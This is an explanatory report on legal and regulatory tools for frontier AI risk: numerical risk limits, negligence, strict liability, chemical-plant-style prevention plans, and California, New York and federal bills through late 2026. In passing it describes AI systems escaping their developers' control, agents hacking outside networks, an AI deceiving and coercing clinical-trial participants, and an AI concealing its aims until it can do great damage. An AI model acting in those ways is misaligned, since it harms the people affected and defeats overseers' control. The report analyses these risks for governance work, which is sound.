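# Accident prevention duties and numerical risk limits for AI developers

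## What a numerical risk limit is and where it fits in risk management

A numerical risk limit is a ceiling on how likely an activity may be to cause harm of a given severity. Regulators have long set such limits for industries where accidents can kill people who never agreed to the risk. In American civil aviation, for example, a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely may have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, 2026). Lawmakers and researchers have proposed similar limits for AI, often together with a legal duty to prevent accidents. The proposals mainly concern frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. The harms at issue include AI help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and AI systems escaping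 their operators' control.

A regulator considering a numerical risk limit has to decide how much risk a developer may impose on the public and who bears the burden of proof. How much risk to allow is largely a value judgment. A limit of zero would rule out every model, as it would every aircraft, so any workable limit accepts some chance of deaths. The burden of proof determines what happens to a model that nobody understands well. The model stays on the market if the regulator must prove that it exceeds the limit, but is kept off if the developer must prove that it falls below. Since estimates of AI risk are still rough, who bears the burden of proof could matter as much as the number chosen.

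### What counts as risk

ISO 31000, the general standard for managing risk in organisations, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes gains as well as losses. ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide for writing safety standards, defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people. Ziosi and colleagues prefer the Guide 51 definition for frontier AI. A public limit needs this definition too, because under ISO 31000 a company could count damage to its own reputation as the main risk of a disaster.

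Risk in the safety sense combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them. A yearly chance of one in 100 that ten people die comes to 0.1 expected deaths a year, and so does a yearly chance of one in 100,000 that 10,000 people die. Few people would regard those two prospects as the same, but both would count equally against a limit on expected deaths alone. Safety regulators often keep likelihood and severity separate for this reason. For example, a limit might allow an accident that kills 50 or more people at most once in 5,000 years. A graph called an F–N curve extends the same idea to accidents of every size.

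A limit stated as a likelihood and a severity is a risk threshold. Risk thresholds are one kind of risk acceptance criterion, a rule for when someone may take a risk. Some of these criteria need no fixed number. For example, ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") requires an operator to keep reducing risk until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth.

### The risk management cycle

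Safety engineers use acceptance criteria within a repeating process. Ziosi and colleagues, who adapt ISO 31000, divide it into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. Suppose, for example, a company wants to release a model that writes and debugs software, and criminals could use it to build ransomware, which locks a victim's computers until the victim pays.

The planning step sets what the assessment covers and how much risk is acceptable. For example, the limit might be that the model may cause a hospital attack that kills ten or more people no more than once in 1,000 years. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a SaferAI study of 12 companies' published safety policies, gives two reasons for setting the limit first. Without an explicit limit, a developer's choice of safeguards still implies one, but outsiders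 have trouble examining it. A written limit also makes it visible when a company later relaxes its standards.

Next the company identifies hazards, such as criminal use of the model, or the model mistakenly deleting patient records while working as an assistant in a hospital's IT department. For general-purpose models, the list has to cover misuse that the developer can reasonably foresee as well as intended uses. Ziosi and colleagues consider the methods for anticipating misuse immature. A hazard missing from the list adds nothing to the estimate, so the total risk looks lower than it is. Stelling and colleagues scored all 12 companies at 10% or less on having a process to find kinds of risk not already on their lists.

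Analysis turns a hazard into a number. Suppose that 200 criminal groups a year would try to use the model against hospitals, that its help would turn failure into success for one group in 1,000, and that one successful attack in 100 would kill ten or more people. Multiplying gives

200 × 1/1,000 × 1/100 = 0.002 such attacks a year, or one in 500 years.

In risk evaluation, the company compares the estimated risk with the limit. Once in 500 years is twice as often as the limit allows, so the company has to reduce the risk or withhold the model.

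In the mitigation step, the developer trains the model to refuse such requests and monitors accounts for misuse. If these measures stop three groups in four, 50 groups remain and the estimate falls to one attack in 2,000 years, which is within the limit. Insurance against lawsuits would not have helped meet the limit. In general risk management, transferring a risk to somebody else is one way of treating it, but Ziosi and colleagues leave transfer out of their account of safety because it does not itself reduce harm.

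The company then repeats the cycle. If a method for getting around the refusals spreads online and the safeguards now stop only one group in four, the estimate rises to about one attack in 670 years. That puts the company over the limit, even though the model has not changed.

The example is much tidier than any real assessment. The comparison depends heavily on figures that no one has counted. If the model's help made the difference for one group in 200 instead of one in 1,000, the company's good result of one attack in 2,000 years would become one in 400 years.

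Safety engineers call the risk before safeguards inherent risk, and the risk that remains afterwards residual risk. Established industries usually compare the residual risk with the limit. AI developers often use a third quantity, marginal risk, which is the risk that a model adds to a baseline. The hospital figures are marginal, since they count only attacks that would have failed without the model. This is reasonable if the baseline is a world without the model, but a company might instead use its competitors' models as the baseline. If a rival already sells a product that is equally helpful to attackers, the marginal risk drops to almost nothing while hospitals are no safer. Ziosi and colleagues warn that with such shifting baselines, the absolute level of risk across the industry could rise undetected.

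### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

In discussions of AI, "threshold" can refer to at least three different measurements, so two people who both want thresholds may want different things.

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a model or developer falls under a rule. Developers can forecast this amount before training begins and measure it easily. It is also loosely related to danger, because more computation has tended to produce more capable models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body of leading AI developers, points out that better algorithms may allow a company to build a high-risk system with less computation than people once thought necessary, while some very large models may have only benign abilities. The Forum considers compute useful at best as a first filter for picking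 out models that deserve a closer look.

A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which additional safety measures become necessary. The Forum's example is a model that can give clear instructions for synthesising a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. Developers can test for abilities, which are more closely related to harm than computation is. But the tests do not measure how many people want to misuse the model, what else they have access to, or how good the defences are. Ziosi and colleagues object that capability thresholds mainly capture whether a harm is possible. They argue that it is harder to justify a particular safeguard, or to judge how strong it should be, when a threshold is not based on a concrete accident scenario.

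The term "capability threshold" has more than one meaning. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) define it by a model's abilities together with adequate safeguards, and caution that others use it to mean the abilities alone. They reserve "red line" for an ability that would be unacceptable whatever the safeguards.

A risk threshold, the limit on likelihood and severity described above, is the only one of these that directly answers the regulator's question of how much risk is too much, but it is also the hardest to apply. Aviation regulators can draw on empirical data and well-understood kinds of failure. For frontier AI, the Forum notes, there is little historical data, failures may take new forms, and the harm depends on hard-to-model interactions between technology and society. The Forum has an interest in the matter because it represents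 companies that a limit would bind, but the experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed, many from academia, government and civil society, also generally agreed that reliable methods for estimating AI risk are lacking.

Because the thresholds have different weaknesses, a regime can use each for a different purpose. A regulator can use computation to decide which models to examine, and capability tests to decide when a developer must strengthen its safeguards. The risk threshold then helps justify where the capability threshold is set. In the hospital example, a model without safeguards meets the limit only if its help allows no more than one group in 2,000 to succeed where it would otherwise have failed. A more helpful model would need safeguards. Tests may be unable to measure an effect that small, so in practice the developer would have to rely on a cruder sign of the same ability.

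### Duties about conduct and limits on outcomes

A legislature can regulate what AI developers do or how much risk results. A conduct duty requires specific precautions, such as testing a model before release or protecting it from theft, or reasonable care in general. An inspector can check compliance by looking at what the company did. A numerical risk limit requires the company to keep the risk below a set number but lets it choose the precautions.

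"Outcome" here means the level of risk, not whether an accident happens. A company can exceed a limit of one disaster in 1,000 years for a decade without an accident. A disaster in the first year would be strong grounds for suspecting that the company had exceeded the limit, but would not prove it on its own.

A company can comply with one kind of rule while breaking the other. The company in the hospital example might have taken every precaution that its competitors take and still be over the limit once the method for defeating its model's refusals has spread. A company with a much weaker model might be under the limit without having taken any precautions.

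A limit can be a useful addition to a duty of conduct. Precautions that suited one generation of models may be inadequate for the next, so a rule that lists them needs constant revision, while a ceiling on deaths can stay the same. A limit also lets a company find cheaper or better safeguards than the ones legislators had in mind.

The reasons for not relying on a limit alone currently seem at least as strong. The developer is usually the one with the information needed to estimate the risk, and it has a commercial interest in a low estimate. Participants in the survey by Schuett and colleagues also worried that companies may underestimate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below a threshold. Precautions such as releasing a model in stages may also give some protection against hazards that nobody has listed, which an estimate cannot cover. A company already under the limit has no further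 reason to adopt a cheap safeguard unless another rule, such as ALARP, requires it.

How much a limit adds to a duty of conduct therefore depends on whether anyone other than the developer can check the estimate. One way to allow this is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The developer bears the burden of proof, and reviewers can challenge its specific claims. The survey participants generally agreed that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds, that governments should be able to enforce them, and that neither companies nor governments should set them alone. Those answers came from 166 of 379 invited experts in the autumn of 2024. They are weaker evidence on whether AI should have thresholds at all, because the questionnaire did not ask that and, as Schuett and colleagues acknowledge, may have implied that thresholds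 are desirable. Some participants doubted in their comments that thresholds were an appropriate tool, given the problems of measurement.

### The Seoul commitments

Thresholds became part of international AI policy at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. On the opening day, 16 companies agreed to the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, China's Zhipu.ai and the United Arab Emirates' Technology Innovation Institute.

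*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, combines obligations about conduct with obligations about outcomes. Each company promised to publish a safety framework and set thresholds at which severe risks, without adequate safeguards, "would be deemed intolerable". The companies' promises to assess risks throughout a model's life and assign responsibility for doing so concern conduct. They also promised to develop or deploy a model further only if they assessed that residual risk would stay below the threshold, and in the extreme not to develop or deploy it at all. This promise concerns outcomes, although each company judges its own compliance.

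The commitments also let each company choose what to measure. A threshold could refer to model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, the setting in which people use the model, or other relevant factors, provided it was possible to assess whether a model had breached it. A company could therefore meet the commitments without estimating a probability. Most companies chose capabilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a research non-profit, lists capability thresholds in nine of the 12 policies that companies had published by December 2025.

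At the same summit, 27 nations agreed in a ministerial statement to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, a paper published in January 2026, reports that no authoritative and universally accepted set of thresholds had yet appeared.

Some companies have stated how severe a harm their risk threshold covers, but none of the 12 whose policies Stelling and colleagues examined stated what probability of that harm it would accept. OpenAI counted a harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. xAI set its cutoff at more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of attack.

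## The legal duty to prevent accidents: reasonable care, strict liability and planned prevention

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments judge their own compliance. Under a legal duty, a court or a regulator would judge it, and lawmakers can write such a duty in several ways. Under negligence law, a developer must take reasonable care and pays for an accident only if it failed to do so. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm however careful it was. A duty of planned prevention requires the developer, before anything has gone wrong, to work out what accidents could happen, put safeguards in place, and keep records that an inspector can check.

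American developers already face the first of these duties. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), argues that tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation, will largely govern frontier AI until legislatures pass stronger rules that apply before harm occurs. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise calls tort liability the country's default method of governing the technology, though courts and legislatures have yet to settle which harms it covers.

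### Reasonable care

American lawyers often explain reasonable care with a formula from a 1947 case about a barge, *United States v. Carroll Towing*. The barge broke loose in New York harbour with nobody aboard, and later sank. Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether its owner should have kept an attendant on it. He compared the burden of the precaution (B) with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L). Someone who omits a precaution is negligent if

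B < P × L.

Many precautions make an accident less likely without ruling it out. In that case P is the reduction in probability. Suppose a model has a 0.3% chance per year of causing a $1 billion loss, and closer monitoring of its users would lower the chance to 0.2%. The reduction is 0.1 percentage points, so the monitoring is worth up to

0.001 × $1 billion = $1 million a year.

A developer that refused to spend $600,000 a year on it would be negligent. A developer that refused to spend $5 million would not.

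The Hand test sets no upper limit on risk. Suppose instead that a model has a 2% yearly chance of causing the $1 billion loss, and that the only effective safeguard would remove the risk but cost $30 million a year. The expected loss is $20 million a year, less than the safeguard would cost, so the developer may leave the risk in place. A limit of 0.1% a year would keep the same model off the market unless the developer paid for the safeguard. ALARP would also require the safeguard, since $30 million is not grossly more than $20 million. But the Hand test requires any safeguard that costs less than the expected loss it would prevent, even from a company whose risk is already far below a limit.

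Judges and juries rarely do this calculation with real figures, and they would struggle to find any for frontier AI. If specialists estimated that the monitoring would cut the risk by somewhere between 0.01 and 1 percentage points, it would be worth between $100,000 and $10 million a year. A court could hardly call a developer unreasonable for choosing a figure in that range.

Courts therefore tend to rely on what others in the industry do. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, notes that courts generally treat a failure to follow safety standards and best practices as strong evidence of negligence. Following them is not a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand's court held the owner of two tugboats liable for sending them to sea without working radios, although most tugs at the time had none. A court could similarly decide that the whole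 AI industry had been careless. But the injured person would usually have to identify a better precaution and prove that it would have prevented the harm.

The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, doubts that many victims could do this. If a company carries out all the standard training and testing before release, and a criminal then gets around the safeguards to run a huge internet scam, he expects the company to escape liability, probably even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to work. Courts also tend to examine how somebody carried out an activity, not whether it was worth doing. When a driver hits a pedestrian, a court considers whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not usually whether the trip was necessary. Courts may therefore not review a developer's most important decision, whether to train or release the model at all.

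The loss can also exceed what the company could pay. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, while the developer's assets and insurance total $20 billion. A safeguard that lowers the yearly probability by 0.1 percentage points is worth $1 billion a year to society. It saves the company and its insurers only $20 million a year, because they can't lose more than $20 billion. L is still the whole loss, so the legal duty is no smaller, but the prospect of a lawsuit gives the company a reason to spend only a fiftieth of what the duty requires.

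Negligence law may even discourage companies from looking for hazards, because victims can later use the documents from an investigation to prove that the company foresaw the harm. Ramakrishnan calls tort liability inadequate and in some respects "actively perverse", and points out that society relies heavily on developers to discover the risks of frontier AI. He concludes that government bodies or neutral experts need the power to investigate and reduce risks in advance.

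### Strict liability

Someone who blasts rock with dynamite has to pay for injuries from flying debris even if they took every precaution. American courts apply this rule to activities they consider "abnormally dangerous", such as blasting and keeping wild animals. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of the law that many courts follow, lists six factors for courts to weigh: how likely harm is, how severe it would be, whether reasonable care could eliminate the risk, whether the activity is in common use, whether it suits its location, and whether its value to the community outweighs the danger. The third *Restatement* reduces the test to two conditions. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use.

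Weil argues that courts can and should treat the creation of powerful AI systems that nobody fully understands as an abnormally dangerous activity. One objection is that AI is in common use. Many people use chatbots at work and at home, and courts do not consider driving abnormally dangerous, although cars kill many people, because almost everybody drives. Supporters of strict liability reply that the relevant activity is training and releasing frontier models, which only a few companies have the computing power to do. *Artificial Intelligence as an Abnormally Dangerous Activity* (2024), an article in the *Temple Law Review*, instead proposes dropping the common-use factor for AI. It also compares AI with nuclear energy, which people considered unpredictable, and therefore abnormally dangerous, when it first appeared.

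The reply about common use seems fairly strong for the training of frontier models, but weaker for an ordinary business that uses one. The other condition is harder to meet. A court would have to find that a highly significant risk remains despite reasonable care, and that finding again depends on a probability that nobody knows. Blasting had a long record of accidents when courts classified it. Frontier AI has no comparable record of catastrophes, so judges would have to rely on testimony from experts who disagree.

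If a court or legislature imposed strict liability, judges would not have to decide which precautions a developer should have taken. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil adds that developers would have a reason to look for new safeguards, whereas negligence law only pushes them to adopt established ones. Critics worry that strict liability would discourage innovation. Weil answers that companies would hold back only products whose risks exceeded their expected benefits, and that governments can subsidise useful research directly instead of letting developers impose risks on others for free.

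Strict liability removes the need to prove fault, but the victim still has to prove what caused the harm. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) explains that this can be difficult with AI because the systems are opaque, they change with use, and several companies may have contributed to one product. Strict liability also doesn't help when a developer goes bankrupt. A developer with $20 billion can pay no more than that after a $1 trillion catastrophe, whether or not the victims have to prove carelessness.

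Weil's proposal for the bankruptcy problem is to charge companies for catastrophes that nearly happened. In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial deceives and coerces people into taking part. A hundred of them suffer $100,000 of harm each, so ordinary compensation comes to $10 million. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of an uninsurable catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. The expected cost of that catastrophe is

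0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion.

The court would add this amount, $20 million for each victim, to the award as punitive damages, so the developer would pay for a risk that never materialised in a case where it can still afford to.

Existing law makes the award in the example hard to obtain. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and this award is 200 times the compensation. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards above a single-digit multiple of the compensation would satisfy constitutional due process. Weil believes that state courts or legislatures could change the doctrine. He prefers legislation, because developers need to know the rules before they decide.

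The proposal also works only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes. Suppose a company and its insurers can pay at most $10 billion in one case. If there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, courts can collect up to $10 trillion, enough to cover a very large disaster. If there are ten, courts can collect up to $100 billion, too little to deter a company from risking a $1 trillion loss. An AI system that concealed its aims until it could do great damage would produce few or no near misses. Weil sees no strong reason to expect such concealment, but acknowledges that regulators might need to approve models in advance in that case.

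Punitive damages of this kind, like a numerical risk limit, depend on an estimate of the probability of a rare disaster. Weil accepts that this probability is hard to estimate, but he responds that every policy for reducing AI risk assumes some estimate, at least implicitly, and that a jury would be better informed than a regulator because it would know how the system had failed. That is true, but a jury that has just heard about a hundred injured people may also overestimate how likely a catastrophe was. An estimate of 2% instead of 0.2% would raise the damages from $2 billion to $20 billion.

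Weil would also require insurance in amounts that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer could not deploy a model unless an insurer agreed to cover it or the developer set aside enough capital of its own. Insurers would therefore have to estimate the risk before release. It is unclear how much cover they would offer. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), insurance brokers generally expect existing policies to pay for most or all of the kinds of AI harm seen so far, but this expectation does not extend to catastrophic risks.

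*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes to make the risk insurable by copying the rules for nuclear power. The developer alone would be strictly liable for defined "critical AI occurrences", but only up to a cap. These rules would keep premiums affordable and let insurers commit more money. Weil opposes a cap because the public would bear any loss above it. He argues that engineers know how to make a nuclear plant safe, but nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe. The disagreement is partly about the purpose of liability, since a cap may help victims collect compensation but weakens the developer's reason to prevent the largest accidents.

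### Planned prevention at chemical plants

Chemical plants also face lawsuits after an accident, but regulators don't rely on that threat alone to prevent one. A release of toxic dioxin near the Italian town of Seveso in 1976 led to European rules on industrial accidents. The United States strengthened its own rules after a gas leak killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984.

The current European law, the Seveso III Directive of 2012, applies to sites that hold more than a set quantity of a dangerous substance. For chlorine, the basic duties start at 10 tonnes and stricter ones at 25 tonnes. Every operator covered must take all necessary measures to prevent major accidents and limit their consequences, and must be able to prove to the authorities at any time that it has done so.

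An operator first notifies the authorities of what it stores and does at the site. It then writes a major-accident prevention policy and sets up a management system to carry it out. If the site holds more than the higher threshold quantity, the operator also submits a safety report. The report describes accident scenarios, their probability or the conditions under which they could occur, and the measures to prevent them. The operator of a new site must submit this report before the site starts operating.

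The operator of a higher-tier site also prepares an emergency plan for the site, and public authorities prepare one for the surrounding area. They test these plans at least every three years. The operator reviews the safety report at least every five years, and sooner after a major accident or when new technical knowledge justifies it. Inspectors visit the site, and the authorities must prohibit it from operating if its preventive measures are seriously deficient.

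American law on chemical accidents combines a broad duty with a detailed programme. Congress added the broad duty, known as the general duty clause, to the Clean Air Act in 1990. It covers anyone who handles extremely hazardous substances, in any quantity. They must identify the hazards of an accidental release, design and maintain a safe facility, and minimise the consequences of any release that occurs.

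The Risk Management Program applies to listed substances above set quantities, such as 2,500 pounds (about 1.1 tonnes) of chlorine. Operators first model a worst case. For a toxic gas, they assume that the largest amount in any one vessel or pipe escapes within ten minutes. They then work out how far away the gas could cause serious injury and how many people live within that distance. Most also model more likely accidents, and they compile the site's accident history for the past five years.

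To prevent accidents, operators of the most hazardous processes then analyse what could fail, write operating procedures, train staff, maintain equipment and review changes before making them. They also investigate incidents and audit their own compliance. Finally, they prepare for emergencies and submit a risk management plan to the Environmental Protection Agency. They must update the plan at least every five years.

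Neither law sets a maximum probability for an accident. An operator can describe how a tank might rupture, and install a relief valve, without knowing whether the rupture would happen once in 1,000 years or once in 10,000. This is a considerable advantage where probabilities are unreliable. But a plan can satisfy the rules and still miss the main danger. In 2013 an explosion at a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, killed 15 people. The company had filed a plan for its ammonia tanks, but the ammonium nitrate that exploded was not on the programme's list. The general duty clause is useful partly because it does not depend on the list.

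### A prevention plan for a training run or release

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues for strict criminal liability by comparing AI agents that escape a developer's control to chemicals that leak into air or water. The comparison supports planned prevention at least as well. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) propose duties to document safety measures for frontier AI, drawing on nuclear energy, aviation software, cybersecurity and healthcare.

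An AI equivalent of the chemical rules would have to require one plan before training and another before release. An AI agent can attack outside systems while its developer is still training or testing it, and a thief can steal a model before its release. The plans might contain the following.

| Step | At a chemical plant | For a training run | For a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide who is covered | Quantity of a dangerous substance | Planned training computation | Abilities found in tests |
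| Describe serious accidents | A tank of chlorine empties in ten minutes | An agent breaks into another company's network, or thieves copy the model | A criminal group uses the model to help make a biological weapon |
| Install safeguards | Relief valves, maintenance, trained operators | Isolated computers, strict access controls, tests at set intervals | Refusal training, account monitoring, release in stages |
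| Prepare for emergencies | Alarms, evacuation, contact with fire services | A named person with authority to stop the run, and a way to warn affected companies | A way to withdraw access quickly and alert the authorities |
| Review the plan | After an accident or a change in the process | When the developer adds computation or gives the model new tools | When users find a way around the safeguards |

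Most entries in the table are duties that an inspector can check, such as keeping test computers off the internet. The descriptions of accidents are weaker than those for chemicals. Engineers know how far a cloud of chlorine spreads, but training computation is only a rough guide to what a model will be able to do. Emergency planning is also less effective for AI if the model itself is stolen or openly published, because people can go on copying it, whereas gas disperses.

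Planned prevention nevertheless seems the easiest of these duties to apply now. It places the burden of proof on the developer, and it is useful even before anyone can estimate the probability of an accident well. But even a complete plan doesn't determine how much remaining risk is acceptable, so an inspector still has to decide whether the safeguards are good enough.

### California's vetoed bill, SB 1047

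In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that combined planned prevention with reasonable care. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations. Before training, a developer would have had to protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety and security protocol. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause "critical harm", which included mass casualties and at least $500 million in damage from certain cyberattacks. The developer would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent unreasonable risks of such harm. The bill did not specify what probability of critical harm was unreasonable.

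Much of the argument was about when the state could act. Anthropic objected to prescriptive rules and to penalties before any harm had occurred. In a letter that Weil discusses, it proposed that a developer should share liability for a catastrophe if its protocol fell short of best practices and the shortfall contributed to the catastrophe. Weil considered this inadequate because best practices may not be good enough for an unsolved technical problem, and because a company cannot compensate the victims of a large enough catastrophe. Before the final vote, legislators replaced the requirement of "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before harm occurred.

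Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by their cost and size, although smaller specialised models could be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied regardless of whether people would use a model in a high-risk setting. California and New York later enacted different laws on frontier AI.

### The Senate negotiations of September 2026

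Two years after the veto, US senators took up a similar duty at the federal level. Majority leader John Thune and Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz, both Republicans, negotiated with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar after reports of AI agents hacking outside systems. Reuters reported on 11 September that the proposal would create a duty of care requiring developers of the most advanced models to design their products with the goal of preventing "catastrophic risks". Negotiators also wanted to let the government block the release of unsafe models, subject to challenge in federal court. States would lose the power to enforce their own laws on certain risks, such as the use of AI to design nuclear or biological weapons.

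A few days later, Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported that the proposal would let the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and send government auditors to test its products. Reuters could not determine what would count as "reasonable". These accounts come from anonymous congressional aides and a lobbyist, and the negotiators were still changing the proposal.

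The power to demand proof would have made this duty different from ordinary negligence, where a victim normally has to show, after an injury, that the defendant was careless. Here the developer would have had to show that it was careful, possibly before any injury, as the operator of a European chemical plant must. But because "reasonable" was undefined, a developer could have cited its competitors' practices, while an official could have demanded precautions that no company had yet adopted. The commerce secretary and the courts would have had to decide case by case what was reasonable. Other federal proposals leave similar gaps. For example, a bill by senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable for failing to implement "reasonable safeguards" against hacking, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*.

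On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce the bill as early as the following week. Within a day, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described disputes in the talks over how far the bill should go. President Donald Trump said that existing powers were adequate, which suggested that he would not sign it. On 16 September, 20 organisations sent the Senate a letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), saying that the government rather than AI companies should set binding safety standards. They also opposed replacing strong state laws with weaker federal ones.

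*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the negotiations were at a standstill by 29 September. Cruz said that the parties had not agreed on the bill and that a committee could consider it only after the November election. Democrats then won majorities in both chambers. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* reported that Cruz afterwards spoke of finding common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress. On 4 December, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported no clear consensus on which core ideas could make it into final legislation, and no agreement on whether federal rules should override state ones. The federal duty of care therefore remained a proposal, and Trump will still be able to veto bills when the new Congress meets in January.

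### Flexible standards and fixed numbers

Legislators may have good reasons to leave "reasonable" undefined. A court can apply a standard of reasonable care to a hazard that legislators never thought of. A flexible standard can also take costs into account, and require more of every company once a better safeguard exists. A fixed number might be badly wrong on the day it becomes law. If no one can tell whether a model's risk is one in 1,000 or one in 100,000 a year, a limit of one in 10,000 seems precise but does not settle whether to release the model.

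Fixed numerical limits have advantages that matter more as the possible harm grows. A developer can compare its risk estimate with a published limit before release. Under a reasonable-care standard, it may not learn what counted as reasonable until a jury decides after an accident. Flexible standards usually improve through a series of cases, but there may be no series if the accident is a catastrophe that might happen only once. Reasonable care also depends partly on what competitors do, so the standard may weaken if they all cut back on testing in a race to release new models, while a fixed limit would stay the same. A limit would also make elected officials responsible for how much risk the public must bear, a choice that a vague statute leaves to companies and courts.

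The strongest argument for flexible standards is that current risk estimates are poor, so it would weaken if the estimates improved. The argument for numerical limits depends less on accuracy than on who should decide how much risk is acceptable, and when. Better estimates would make such limits easier to apply, but would not alone settle whether to adopt them.

A legislature can also combine the two. American courts commonly treat violating a safety statute as negligence in itself, but complying with the statute does not automatically excuse a company that omitted an obvious precaution. If courts treated a numerical limit the same way, a developer would breach its duty by exceeding the limit and would still owe reasonable care below it. Victims would gain little, however, if they had to prove that the risk had been above the limit, because they would need the same probability that is hard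 to establish under the Hand test. A rule like Seveso's, which makes the operator prove that its measures are sufficient, would make the developer deal with that difficulty instead.

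## The numbers in American AI safety laws and bills

California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law on frontier AI, and there are several federal proposals, including one from Anthropic. Legislators have mostly left words like "reasonable" undefined, but the laws and proposals use numbers to set which companies are covered, how large a disaster counts as a catastrophe, how soon a company must report an incident, and how large a fine it faces. None of them sets a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe.

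### Which companies California's SB 53 covers

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and the other two states later copied much of its wording. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained using more than 10^26 computing operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second (about the peak speed of a leading AI chip from 2023), would need nearly four months to perform that many. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total, so a company can't stay under the threshold by splitting the training into stages.

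Anyone who trains or starts training such a model is a "frontier developer" and must publish basic information about each new model and report serious incidents. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year is a "large frontier developer" and has further duties.

Only large frontier developers face SB 53's fines for failing to publish or report. A start-up with $100 million in revenue could train a frontier model, conceal an incident and pay no fine under the law. The revenue test spares small companies the cost of compliance, but a company's revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous its models are. The legislature acknowledged in the statute that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that further laws may then be needed.

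### How SB 53 defines a catastrophe

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight.

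Ten separate attacks that kill 20 people each fall below these thresholds, despite killing 200 in total. An incident that kills 50 people and injures nobody else also falls below them, although one that seriously injures 51 people counts. A fall in a company's share price does not count towards the $1 billion.

The definition also excludes harm from information that is publicly accessible in similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model of the kind the law covers). A developer can argue that a textbook already explains what its model explained, but not that a competitor's chatbot does. In effect, this gives California a baseline for marginal risk that doesn't shift as the whole industry becomes more dangerous.

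The statute refers to probability only in the words "foreseeable and material". Suppose one model has a one-in-ten chance each year of killing 1,000 people and another has a one-in-a-million chance. Most people would call the first risk material and many would not call the second material, but the statute sets no threshold between them. A court might borrow a test from securities law, though that would still not give developers a numerical threshold. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that whether a possible merger is material to investors depends on both its probability and its magnitude. Under that test, a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people might be material even if the same chance of killing 60 was not.

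### What SB 53 makes companies do

SB 53 would not set a risk limit even if its definition of catastrophic risk were precise, because the law does not forbid catastrophic risk. It requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The company chooses its own capability thresholds for deciding whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and the framework must describe how it sets them and how it applies safeguards.

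If a developer honestly concludes that its new model has a 3% chance per year of helping somebody kill more than 50 people, SB 53 still allows the release, provided that the company's own framework allows it and the company publishes a summary of the assessment and its result. The publicity might well deter the company from releasing the model, and the company could still face a negligence claim after an accident.

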